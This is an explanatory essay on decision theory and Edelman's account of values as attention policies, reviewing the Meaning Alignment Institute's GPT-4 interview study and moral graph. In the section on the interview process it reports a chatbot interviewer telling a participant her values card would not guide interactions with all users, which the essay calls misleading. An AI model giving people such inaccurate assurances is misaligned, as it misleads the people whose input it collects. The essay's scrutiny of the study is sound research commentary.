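# Values as policies over what to notice, compared with values as quantities to maximize

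## Two ways to model what an agent values

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind agents' choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, though it is nearly always a person. Decision theorists usually model what an agent values as a quantity. They rank the outcomes she could bring about, assign a number to each, and describe her as making that number as large as she can. On a rival view, to hold a value is to have a standing policy about what to look for and what to count as a reason when choosing.

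Both models can describe the same person making the same choice, so it takes some care to find where they disagree.

### Preferences and utility functions

The usual model begins with an agent's comparisons between options. She prefers one option to another when she judges it more desirable, and she is indifferent when she judges them equally desirable. These comparisons make up a preference ordering, which decision theorists normally require to meet two conditions. Completeness means that for every pair of options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she also ranks C at least as high as A.

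Both conditions can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between teaching two more people to read and letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality does not require anyone to rank these options. Transitivity has a stronger defence, the money pump. Suppose someone would swap A for B and B for C, yet strictly prefers A to C and would pay a little to get A back. After three trades, each of which she agreed to, she holds A again but has less money.

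An ordering over a finite set of options that meets both conditions is easy to turn into numbers. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman imagines a woman, Jill, who lists foods on lined paper, with the ones she prefers on higher rows and ties on the same row. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes, so any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is a utility function. For three rows, 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 50 and 51. Hausman writes that utility "is not something people seek or accumulate." Jill takes a banana over an apple because she prefers bananas, not because the banana has more utility in it.

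In this setting, maximizing means only choosing an option that no other available option beats on the chosen measure. Jill prefers bread to a banana, but the shop has run out of bread, so she maximizes by taking the banana. She would also maximize by taking the pineapple, which she ranks equally with the banana. Maximizing doesn't require greed or selfishness. A parent who would die to save a child is maximizing too, if the parent ranks the child's survival above their own.

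### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A bare ordering stops being enough once the agent does not know what her choice will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a good example. Someone going for a long walk has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. The standard advice is to compare expected utilities. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that act, and add up the results:

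EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here are two ways of numbering the walker's outcomes. Both put them in the same order.

| | Wet | Dry, with umbrella | Dry, hands free | EU of taking it | EU of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Numbering 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

She should take the umbrella under numbering 1 and leave it at home under numbering 2. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as on how the outcomes are ranked, and somebody has to explain where the gaps come from.

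Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to measure the gaps between the outcomes an agent ranks. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at three chances in four, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok scores 0.75. If they score 1 and 5, Bangkok scores 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not.

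This assumes that she judges lotteries by their expected utility. To characterize that assumption, von Neumann and Morgenstern added two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that whenever she ranks B between A and C, some lottery with A and C as its prizes is as good to her as B. Independence requires that if she ranks B at least as high as A, she keeps that ranking when each is combined in a lottery with the same other prize at the same odds. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries in the same order as she does.

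People will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a small risk of death for ten dollars. This behavior fits the continuity axiom, which sounds too strong to some people because hardly anyone would say yes if offered a gamble between ten dollars and death.

Independence is more disputed. In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that still divides decision theorists. In one version, a ticket is drawn from a hundred numbered tickets. A player can take $2,400 whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain money. If the $2,400 prize is removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, the choice becomes $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, and many people switch to the larger prize. Independence rules out this switch because both options lost the same thing, and no utility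 function over those sums of money fits both choices.

The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences meet its conditions, and many sensible people violate those conditions in Allais's choices. It also doesn't imply that an agent who meets the conditions consults a utility function in her head. Another encyclopedia entry, also titled *Decision Theory*, explicitly describes expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, and says that rational agents need only act as if they maximize it. The theorem would still hold for an agent who arrived at her ranking by habit or by following her sister's advice.

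The theorem also leaves out why she ranks things as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that expected utility theory lacks the concepts to describe an agent's reasons for her preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this a central complaint. It says that researchers have for decades modelled both people and machines with utility functions or preference relations, which capture what an agent chooses but not why.

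### Choosing a restaurant for an old friend

The rival view is easiest to see in an example from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a paper on collecting people's values to guide the training of language models. Someone is choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend. She looks for somewhere that allows intimacy, perhaps with tables set well apart and waiters who leave people alone. On an ordinary working day, she would look for quick service and a low price, and might not notice how far apart the tables were.

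She also checks that the place is open. Klingefjord and colleagues do not count that as one of her values, because opening hours, unlike intimacy, have nothing to do with what she wants to honour or cherish.

A decision theorist can easily account for the woman's behaviour on both days, because the objects of preference are supposed to include everything that matters to the agent. Hausman, for instance, has no preference between coffee and beer as such. He prefers one to the other only in a particular setting, such as at seven in the morning with cereal, or on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. Similarly, the woman prefers a slow, quiet restaurant to a fast, cheap one for dinner with her friend, and has the opposite preference for lunch on a Tuesday. This ordering is consistent, but it leaves out how she came to be comparing those restaurants.

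We can split her choice into three steps. First, she notices certain considerations, which are features of a situation or option that an agent can count for or against choosing it, such as intimacy or price. Then she assembles an option set, the tiny fraction of all restaurants that she actually compares. Finally, she applies a choice rule to select one option from the set. The rule might be to maximize, or to take the first place that seems good enough. Real choices are messier, since a restaurant that turns up by chance can remind her of something she had forgotten to look for. But the three steps can vary independently, so anyone describing her values has to specify which step they mean.

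The standard model mostly covers the last step of a decision, when the agent chooses among her options. Hausman describes it as largely abstracting from deliberation: constraints and beliefs determine which actions the agent considers feasible, and she picks the one she already ranks highest. In this model, her values are in the ranking. The rival view places them at the start of the decision, in what she looks for, so they also affect which options she considers.

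Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, argues for modeling values as policies with an example from conversation. He is with colleagues and says something witty, choosing that remark over silence and over his second-best quip. The quips were among his options because he had earlier begun to look for witty things to say. He thinks this earlier choice reveals more about him. Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices, a method known as revealed preference, miss the earlier choice because they take the list of options as given. Edelman calls what he adopted earlier an attentional policy. This report uses the term "attention policy" for a standing practice of looking for certain considerations in a certain kind of situation. Edelman proposes, roughly, that a person's values are the attention policies she holds for their own sake. "Attention" here is unrelated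 to the neural network component of the same name.

### Where the two views really differ

If the woman chooses consistently enough, the theorem applies to her too, and some utility function fits her choices. So having a utility function does not generally distinguish maximizers from people with attention policies.

Attention can, however, threaten the consistency that the theorem needs. Imagine a buyer comparing cars in pairs. She prefers B to A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it looks better. Her preferences form a circle because each comparison brought a different consideration to mind. The philosopher Larry Temkin, among others, argues that this isn't necessarily a mistake. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how she sees the car, then "car A next to B" and "car A next to C" are different options, and her preferences, correctly described,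 don't form a circle. If the comparison doesn't change how she sees the car, she isn't justified in ranking A differently.

Broome's manoeuvre works, but anyone who can redescribe options freely can make any pattern of choice fit expected utility theory, so the theory then forbids nothing. Allais's pattern fits, for example, if winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. To prevent this, Broome adds a rule that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. As Hausman points out, applying that rule requires a substantive theory of what is rational, which the formal conditions on preference do not supply.

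So we should judge the two views by what one must know besides an agent's utility function to predict or explain her choice, not by whether such a function can describe her. Suppose the woman would have ranked a certain noodle bar above everything on her list, but never came across it because she was searching for intimacy. Her full ordering over all restaurants, if anyone could write it down, would give the wrong prediction of where she eats. One also needs her option set, which depends on what she was looking for. A defender of the standard model can fairly answer that search is itself a choice with its own trade-offs, and that the same theory covers it. But the defender must then model the search, which is where the rival view starts.

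The difference matters in practice because maximizing a slightly wrong quantity can lead to extremal behaviour, which means choosing options at the far edge of what is possible, where some things of value are driven to very low levels. A person who chose restaurants purely for quiet, with a whole country to pick from, might take her friend to an empty restaurant three hours' drive away with terrible food. Something similar happens on a larger scale when companies tune recommendation engines to maximize engagement. As Edelman and colleagues note, users end up scrolling compulsively, which undermines their own deeper goals.

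A woman choosing a quiet place to meet an old friend doesn't pursue quiet to the extreme. She may be attending to many other things, she may stop searching long before she reaches the extreme, or she may have a better measure of a good evening than "quiet". These explanations have different consequences for building an agent that behaves as sensibly as she does. It is unclear whether agents whose values are policies about what to notice would avoid the extreme choices that maximizing a flawed quantity can produce, because an agent that notices all the right things still needs a rule for choosing, and that rule could be to maximize.

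## Attention policies held for their own sake

Most drivers consistently watch the road, but hardly anyone would call this attention policy one of their values. Edelman therefore needs a way to separate the attention policies that are values from those that only help people stay alive and employed. In his 2021 draft paper, he works backwards from a person's choice, asking first how she came by her options and then what kind of judgement led her to look for options like those.

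Economists and designers of recommender systems rely on revealed preference because it is detailed, covers every part of life, and doesn't need an expert to decide what is good for other people. But people also choose things because someone misled them, or buy a car because they can't get to work without one, and those choices count the same as any others. Edelman wanted another source of information about values that kept most of the strengths of revealed preference.

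### Looking before choosing

Before picking a remark, Edelman's witty speaker tries out phrases in his head and watches the conversation for things he could reframe as a joke. In a draft from two months earlier, Edelman (2021) compares this kind of policy to calling one's mother on Sundays, which people do without weighing the costs and benefits each week. Like Herbert Simon and Michael Bratman, he thinks people need such policies because they can't work everything out each time.

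An attention policy has to specify what to look for, so "be honest" is too vague to be one. One person might attend to what she feels about each topic and let it show. Another might attend to false impressions a listener could form, and add disclaimers to prevent them. Both would say they value honesty, but the second might never mention a feeling.

Edelman thinks an interviewer can check whether someone really has a policy. A person who looks for chances to be vulnerable with friends should be able to recall several recent ones, including some she didn't take. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, doesn't try to be vulnerable when giving directions to a stranger, or with his dad.

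Attention policies also compete, because attention is limited. Edelman wants his words to be kind, honest, tactful, humble and inspiring all at once, but while he is trying to think of a quip he isn't looking for something helpful to say. The June draft describes this as a choice not to be helpful. That seems a little strong for someone who never thought of being helpful, although Edelman acknowledges that people often make such choices unconsciously. His main point is that holding one attention policy leaves less attention for others. Plenty of people admire endless compassion, but few can practice it on a working day, so the policies someone keeps are better evidence of her priorities than a list of things she admires.

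### Instrumental and constitutive judgements

In the second step, Edelman compares three people's reasons for adopting an attention policy. One watches the road to avoid crashing. Another speaks carefully at work because his boss fires anyone who is imprecise. The third has decided to be more honest with friends. She recently told a friend about something she was struggling with, and since then the friendship has felt closer, she finds it easier to think of what to say, and the friend has been unexpectedly helpful.

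All three can list benefits. The driver and the employee use them as a rational choice theorist would expect, to show that the policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Edelman calls this an instrumental judgement, which concerns causes and effects. The third person treats the benefits as evidence that honesty is part of what a good friendship is, at least for her. Edelman calls this a constitutive judgement, which concerns parts and wholes. She makes it by asking herself whether a friendship without honesty could still be good, or whether it would be a lesser thing.

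A person holds an instrumental attention policy only because it helps bring about some further result. She holds a constitutive attention policy because she sees attending in that way as itself part of living well. Klingefjord and colleagues, who build on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, later put nearly the same condition into their definition of a value, although they admit in a footnote that such distinctions are "a bit vague".

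A policy adopted for a particular benefit can come to be held for its own sake. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early version of the account, describes someone who has not been honest with a friend. On Monday he is honest in order to clear the air. This helps in so many ways that by Tuesday he has decided to be honest in all his relationships and can't point to any single reason. The early version first calls Monday's honesty instrumental and Tuesday's intrinsically valuable. Its author then doubts that anyone can systematically separate the two, and speaks of focused and diffuse benefits instead. The August paper returned to a distinction between two kinds of judgement and added tests to support it.

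### Four tests

The first test is to ask why the policy is wise. The driver gives one or two reasons, each aimed at the single outcome of staying alive. The honest friend gives loosely connected reasons and feels that she has only begun to discover them. The June draft describes the first pattern as a chain, in which the reason fails if any link breaks. For example, if the employee speaks carelessly, his boss will hear something he dislikes, and then the employee will lose his job. The second pattern is a star, in which no reason depends on another. The friend would stay honest even if she turned out to be less helpful than she thought.

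The second test is to imagine that the stated reasons no longer apply. If the employee learned that his speech had no bearing on whether he keeps his job, he would probably be glad to think about something else. Suppose the honest friend could magically get the same benefits without opening up. If she would still want to be honest, her stated reasons were not her only reasons.

Imagining that a policy no longer works is different from imagining that the person no longer needs it, and the two thought experiments can lead to different conclusions. Edelman's own story is closer to the first. He used to pick colleagues for their brilliance, effectiveness and sense of play, until he noticed that he and one colleague were both excited to take part in the same long-term trends. He now looks for this first. His teams seem more likely to stick together, but he says he would go on hiring this way even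 if he knew they wouldn't last any longer. It is easy to believe that he would keep the policy without one or two of its benefits, but harder to believe that he would keep it without any, since the benefits were his evidence for the constitutive judgement.

The third test is whether a person would be happy to have a clone of herself carry out the policy, or to automate the result. Most drivers would happily let a machine watch the road, but very few people would send a clone to confide in their friends.

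The last test is what she attends to while she follows the policy. Someone with an instrumental policy keeps part of her attention on the result, so that she can change course if the policy stops working, whereas someone with a constitutive policy gives all her attention to the thing itself.

Edelman reports that these conditions "almost always coincide". His evidence is his own experience. The paper's appendix for an interview transcript contains only a short introduction and the words "to be done".

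### Janet's job

Edelman applies this to Janet, who takes a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says the job is the only way her kids can eat, that she would feel a crushing guilt if she didn't take it, and that she might lose custody of them. She also says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. An economist who looked only at her choice would record a preference for the job.

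Edelman would first check whether taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for Janet, by asking when it matters to her and how she came to think so. Even if it is, this particular choice might not express it, so he would also ask what other options she considered and what she was looking for when she found them. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she should have come across a wide variety, which might have included moving in with her sister or retraining. If she was desperately looking for any job that would feed the children, her list would be narrower. In that case, he says, she really prefers a better situation, one in which she could choose by her values.

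He calls a choice meaningful if it expresses the person's values, and proposes that welfare calculations and recommender systems count only meaningful choices, to stop rewarding companies that force people into choices. He also suggests asking people like Janet whether they wish their situation had been different, though he isn't sure how to use the answers.

The test of Janet's search could mislead if her rent is due on Friday. Looking only at job adverts may then be the responsible thing to do, so responsibility could be guiding her even if her list is short. The proposal would also probably discard poor people's choices most often, because need drives more of what they do. Janet's choice may reveal little about how she wants to live, but it does suggest that she would be worse off without the job, and a welfare calculation that ignored her choice would lose that information.

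### Causes and slogans

Edelman intends these tests to exclude many things that people call values. He excludes social visions, which are ideas about what is right for everyone or for some group, such as how a father should behave. He also excludes political causes, and standards that people push others to meet or try to meet themselves. What a scientist does only to get tenure or collect citations doesn't count as a value either, but intellectual humility does if she thinks it is part of doing science well.

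A woman who has spent her life trying to end child labour is working towards one state of the world. She would be delighted if it came about without her, she would gladly give the work to a clone, and she watches results closely. By all four tests her policy is instrumental, yet most people would call ending child labour one of her deepest values. Edelman can fairly answer that he is defining a different sense of the word, but then his account covers only part of what people mean when they ask others to respect their values.

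In Values-Based Data Science & Design, Andrew believes that dishonesty is undermining democracy, so he denounces lies and tries to set an example. He finds this meaningful, though he does it to serve a social vision. Values-Based Data Science & Design suggests that the meaning comes from a different policy, which is to grapple with the biggest problem he can see. One could check by asking him whether spreading honesty felt less meaningful when he didn't feel he was grappling with a big problem, and whether he has found such grappling meaningful when it had nothing to do with honesty. A woman fighting child labour may also find meaning in grappling with a big problem. But if someone offered to support her love of grappling with problems and ignored the children, she would think they had misunderstood what she cares about.

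Slogans raise a similar difficulty. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another, and they ask people who make such statements what they attended to in their own choices. Edelman and colleagues describe people who wanted a chatbot to tell a Christian girl not to have an abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, these people attended to things like chances for her to consult mentors with more life experience. More people can share that concern, but it omits the prohibition, which some of the original respondents presumably still believed in.

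### Is living well one more quantity?

A decision theorist could reply that Edelman has only changed which quantity is being maximized. If honesty is part of good friendship, and good friendship is part of living well, then perhaps living well is the quantity the honest friend is trying to increase.

Edelman's account gives this reply some support. He says that the evidence for a constitutive judgement looks a lot like costs and benefits, and one of his arguments for making such judgements is that they save effort. A person can decide once that friendship should include honesty, instead of asking about each friendship. But if saving effort were the only reason to make a constitutive judgement, it would be a shortcut for a calculation, and someone who could calculate instantly would have no use for it.

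The claim about parts and wholes is a better defence. The driver can describe her goal, arriving alive, without mentioning the road, so she can look for a more efficient way to reach it, such as the train. The honest friend can't replace honesty with a more efficient means to an honest friendship, because honesty is part of that friendship.

She could still try to maximize the number of honest friendships she has, and lie to one friend to keep three others. The condition in the last of the four tests rules this out, because someone whose attention is wholly on being honest with the friend in front of her isn't counting honest friendships. That attention is part of how she carries out the policy, and it doesn't follow from her belief that honesty is part of friendship. An agent built to be like her would need both the belief and this way of attending.

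Values held as policies can also be turned into a quantity later. Klingefjord and colleagues collect values to form an alignment target, which they define as a data structure that engineers can turn into an objective function and then approximately optimize in training. The people who supplied the values may have held them as policies, but training would push up a score. That score would be a proxy for what people really want, with the usual risk that training raises the score without producing what they want.

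### Where the tests disagree

Edelman's examples are easy to sort, but the next two are harder. A mother listens at bedtime for what is frightening her son. A religious woman keeps her mind on God while she prays, because God commands it and not for any reward. In the table, a "yes" counts in favor of calling a policy constitutive.

| | Watching the road | Honesty with friends | Listening for a son's fears | Attentive prayer as a duty |
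|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are her reasons many and loosely connected? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would she keep the policy if the benefits came anyway? | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Would she refuse to hand it to a clone? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is her attention wholly on the policy, with none on results? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The mother fails the last test because she keeps checking whether her son is calmer, and tries something else if he isn't. She would be a worse mother if she didn't. If we counted this checking as part of her policy, because she attends to how he is doing, we could also count the driver's staying in her lane as part of watching the road, and the test would no longer distinguish the mother from the driver.

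The religious woman has one reason, and it doesn't point to a result she is trying to bring about, so her case is neither a chain nor a star. Edelman might say that she is conforming to a standard, but that would exclude a large part of religious life from his account. Or he might accept her policy as constitutive, in which case diffuse reasons are a common sign of a constitutive policy but not a requirement.

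The clone test also picks up ordinary pleasures, since nobody wants a clone to eat their ice cream for them. In *Transcript of EP 325*, a podcast interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman offers a way to tell tastes from values. Someone who prefers vanilla doesn't wish for a wiser preference, but someone who is learning to hire people may well want a mentor who does it better. This helps exclude pleasures like ice cream, but it is a fifth test that the 2021 paper doesn't include.

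The early version raises two further cases. Brenda is drinking her morning tea when she sees a bird at the feeder and feels that they are both explorers of what it is like to be alive. The experience is deeply meaningful to her, but she doesn't know how to repeat it, so she has no attention policy. Carla is so good at being vulnerable with friends that she never thinks about it, so she has no attention policy either. The early version answers that people like Brenda learn over time to live out such experiences, and that for every Carla, someone else still has to pay attention. That may satisfy a designer compiling a list of values from a whole population, but it is an odd description of Carla, because it implies that she lost a value by getting good at it. It would be better to say that she still notices openings for vulnerability without being aware of it, though an interviewer would then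 have trouble learning this from her.

### Cruel policies can pass

A policy can pass all four tests without being a good one. A colleague of Edelman's witty speaker, for example, might look for openings to humiliate people and have many loose reasons for doing so: it keeps him sharp, it makes meetings livelier, and he feels most himself when he does it. He would carry on if nobody laughed, he would never leave it to a clone, and it absorbs him completely. If he also thinks his life would be lesser without it, it is one of his values by Edelman's definition.

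Edelman could accept this, since he set out to find what people value and says that constitutive judgements can be mistaken. The man might discover that his colleagues are afraid of him and decide that he had the overall pattern wrong, but he might not. As a further filter, Edelman and colleagues suggest asking whether a value improves on another, for instance by correcting an error or omission. But they leave the verdict to the person who holds the value, or to the moral community, and some communities admire cruelty.

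### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues, in *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), group attention policies with other "thick models of value." "Thick" is a term from philosophy and anthropology for descriptions that include the purpose and social meaning of what people do. A thick model includes a view of what a value is and how values fit together, but leaves open which values anyone should hold. They compare it to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences without determining what they say.

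Edelman and colleagues contrast thick models with preference orderings and with free text. They object to preference orderings mainly because these mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts her career before her relationships produces the same ordering whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to fix this, for example by leaving out choices that people make under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to leave out requires a judgement about what is good for people, which the preferences themselves don't supply.

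*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) holds that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about values but the wrong thing to aim at. Edelman's treatment of Janet fits this view well, since he filters the preference relation rather than discarding it.

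Free text means written principles such as "be helpful", with no account of what helpfulness involves. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts could each count as helpful, and the principle doesn't specify which the system should choose. If the developers add "but be safe" after an accident, they can't predict how the two principles will interact. People can also write slogans as free text just as easily as values.

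Some experimental evidence suggests that short descriptions of values leave out a lot. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour shifted on others, using 66 values from the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. They then tried to predict the shifts from how similar the values were. Similarity between the written descriptions was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match in order. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the values in context reached 0.45. Comparing written examples of behaviour also worked much better than comparing descriptions. But Liu and colleagues didn't test attention policies, and a list of things to attend to is still text.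 Such a list might predict better than a short description because it is closer to behaviour, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman proposed checking whether a thick model's format can express values people already recognise, such as a particular style of honesty, and whether it excludes things that clearly aren't values. Attention policies can express different styles of honesty. They do less well on exclusion, because the same tests that keep out bribes and slogans also keep out the campaign against child labour, and let in the man who enjoys humiliating people.

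Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is at an early stage. In *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the group behind the paper calls it a position paper on conceptual foundations. The paper lists problems for all three approaches, and for thick models these include "Still mostly theoretical" and a shortage of implementations. Elsewhere it says that thick models are already in use, but in its main example, Klingefjord and colleagues collected values from people but did not train a model on them. The paper also lists as an open question whether values collected as attention policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that its users would endorse.

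## Asking people what they attend to

Finding out which of someone's attention policies are values takes patient interviewing. In the main trial of the idea on members of the public, Klingefjord and colleagues used a chatbot as the interviewer. They recruited 500 people, chosen to represent the US by age, sex and political affiliation, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded the trial.

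Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent whose ten-year-old spends all his time at his computer and won't do his homework asks how to make him behave. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant then told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. Half the participants finished the whole process within 15 minutes.

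### From a slogan to a card

Most people begin with a goal, a rule or a slogan. To find out what they attend to, the chatbot can ask what they look for in similar choices, or what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about a time when they lived by the value. If they can't think of one, it asks what someone they admire would pay attention to.

It then checks that participants value the things they list for their own sake, and writes a values card. A card has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity and openings to guide someone towards their passions. Participants can ask for changes until they are happy with the card.

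In an interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full, a woman first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked about a difficult decision that her faith had guided. She recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian then, but would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She remembered how scared she had been, and said that she now thinks about how others would feel. The chatbot gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", which lists actions that fit the user's religious beliefs and the consequences of not adhering to them, but leaves out her fear and her concern for others.

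She objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading, because the project aimed to produce a single model that people of every party and culture would consider wise. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended.

She described only one decision in any detail, and by her own account she would not have followed the policy on her card when making it. She may well follow it now, but the chatbot never got a recent example from her.

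Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card, so the format is easy to use, even for people who start with a slogan. But GPT-4 wrote the cards, and a card can be based on what someone the participant admires would attend to, so some cards may describe policies the participant has never followed.

Klingefjord and colleagues also merged cards that seemed to express the same value, which left 85 values. Their main criterion was that someone following either card would attend to exactly the same things. When a new card matched an existing one, the participant saw the existing card instead of her own. In a later check, 95% of people felt the merged card represented them well.

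### Voting on which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of values. They rejected an ordinary vote, which would pick the most popular cards, because it doesn't account for people's different circumstances or for how they learn from experience. They defined "wiser" relative to a context, which is a short phrase such as "when advising someone in distress". A person considers one value wiser than another in a context if, once she learns to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second there. The first might clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it with something else.

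Participants found it easier to judge this from a story. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who had moved from one value to another. In one, a parent who had tried to instil discipline realises that the point was to give the child a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can do this better. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option.

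If most voters agreed and few thought the change went the other way, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. They call the cards, arrows and contexts together a moral graph. Theirs had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the top values in each context, they used PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. Three approaches from the graph illustrate how it works: listing diverse viewpoints, helping the user find a mentor, and helping the user think critically about the viewpoints. Suppose one participant judges mentors wiser than lists, and another judges critical thinking wiser than mentors. If we count only votes, mentors and critical thinking tie with one each.

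PageRank gives every value a base score, say 1, and passes a share of each value's total, usually 85%, to the values that people judged wiser:

- Lists: 1
- Mentors: 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85
- Critical thinking: 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57

Critical thinking ranks first because the vote for mentors over lists also counts in its favor. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

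Nobody in the example compared critical thinking with lists, so the method has to assume that "wiser than" is transitive. Votes could instead form a cycle, like the car buyer's preferences, because GPT-4 decides separately for each pair what the two values have in common. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in the graph, and ignored its arrows. This is weak evidence of consistency, because the project also had a rule against adding arrows that would complete a cycle.

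They hoped that PageRank would help people with relevant experience be heard. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, this value rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario, and that value came up in only 22% of those interviews.

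The stories are a bigger worry, because the researchers had GPT-4 write each one so that the change would look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. In *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report on its trial, Edelman and Klingefjord say that 71 possible arrows had enough votes to consider, and that they dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. This may be because Americans largely agree about wisdom or because GPT-4's stories were persuasive. One could find out by writing an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction for every pair and counting how many people accept that one too.

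### What the survey answers measure

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. People who had opened with a slogan felt as well represented as everyone else, which counts against the suspicion that the chatbot had talked them out of their views. But many people who approved a merged card were approving words from someone else's interview. The merging may have been accurate, or the cards, like horoscopes, may be agreeable enough that almost anyone would recognize themselves in them.

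Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison groups of 300 people on Pol.is, a platform where users vote on each other's short statements. The interviewed group gave higher ratings on every relevant question. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review of this project and nine others, reports that some teams found their online recruits unusually optimistic about AI. Optimism could inflate the 89.1%, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between the groups, because the researchers sampled the Pol.is groups in an equivalent way. The gap could still come from spending 15 minutes with an attentive listener. An equally long interview that ends in an ordinary statement of principle could separate this effect from that of the format.

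Another figure, 89%, has been overstated. Participants saw their own card beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues write in their abstract that 89% thought the final graph was fair, and in an appendix that 89% of people with a less wise value endorsed the winner ahead of their own. Edelman and colleagues later wrote that 89% found both the process and the output fair. The question about position supports none of these broader claims. People can accept an election as fair and still think that the wrong candidate won, and a participant who accepts her card's position may not intend to attend to what the winning card lists.

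The researchers also tested whether cards from one scenario would apply to another. They showed participants a mix of cards from all three scenarios and asked which would be wise to use in the scenario they had picked. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from other scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalize.

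They may be right, but they chose the cards in each mixture for their similarity to the participant's own card, which would tend to exclude any that obviously didn't fit. The near-tie is also hard to reconcile with their claim that the cards are fine-grained. If a card is equally suitable for a girl considering an abortion, a boy avoiding his homework and a question about rioters' weapons, it may just be vague, which is what they criticize written principles for.

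All of these figures come from what people said about cards. To learn whether people choose by the policies on their cards, someone would have to give them a real decision, record which options they looked at and what they asked about, and check whether the cards predicted what they did. Interviewing the same people again a month later would also help, since OpenAI reports that many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. The Meaning Alignment Institute says that 71% of participants found the process clarifying, which suggests that some of them may have formed the policy on their card during the interview.

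The sample was also entirely American. Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well the process would work in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They also expect some conflicts to be about who wins and who loses, with no wiser value that both sides could accept. For those conflicts, they suggest separate models for different groups, or a vote.

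### Turning the graph into a score

Klingefjord and colleagues built the graph as an alignment target, so training a language model on it means turning it into a rule that scores the model's behaviour (an objective function) and approximately optimizing that score.

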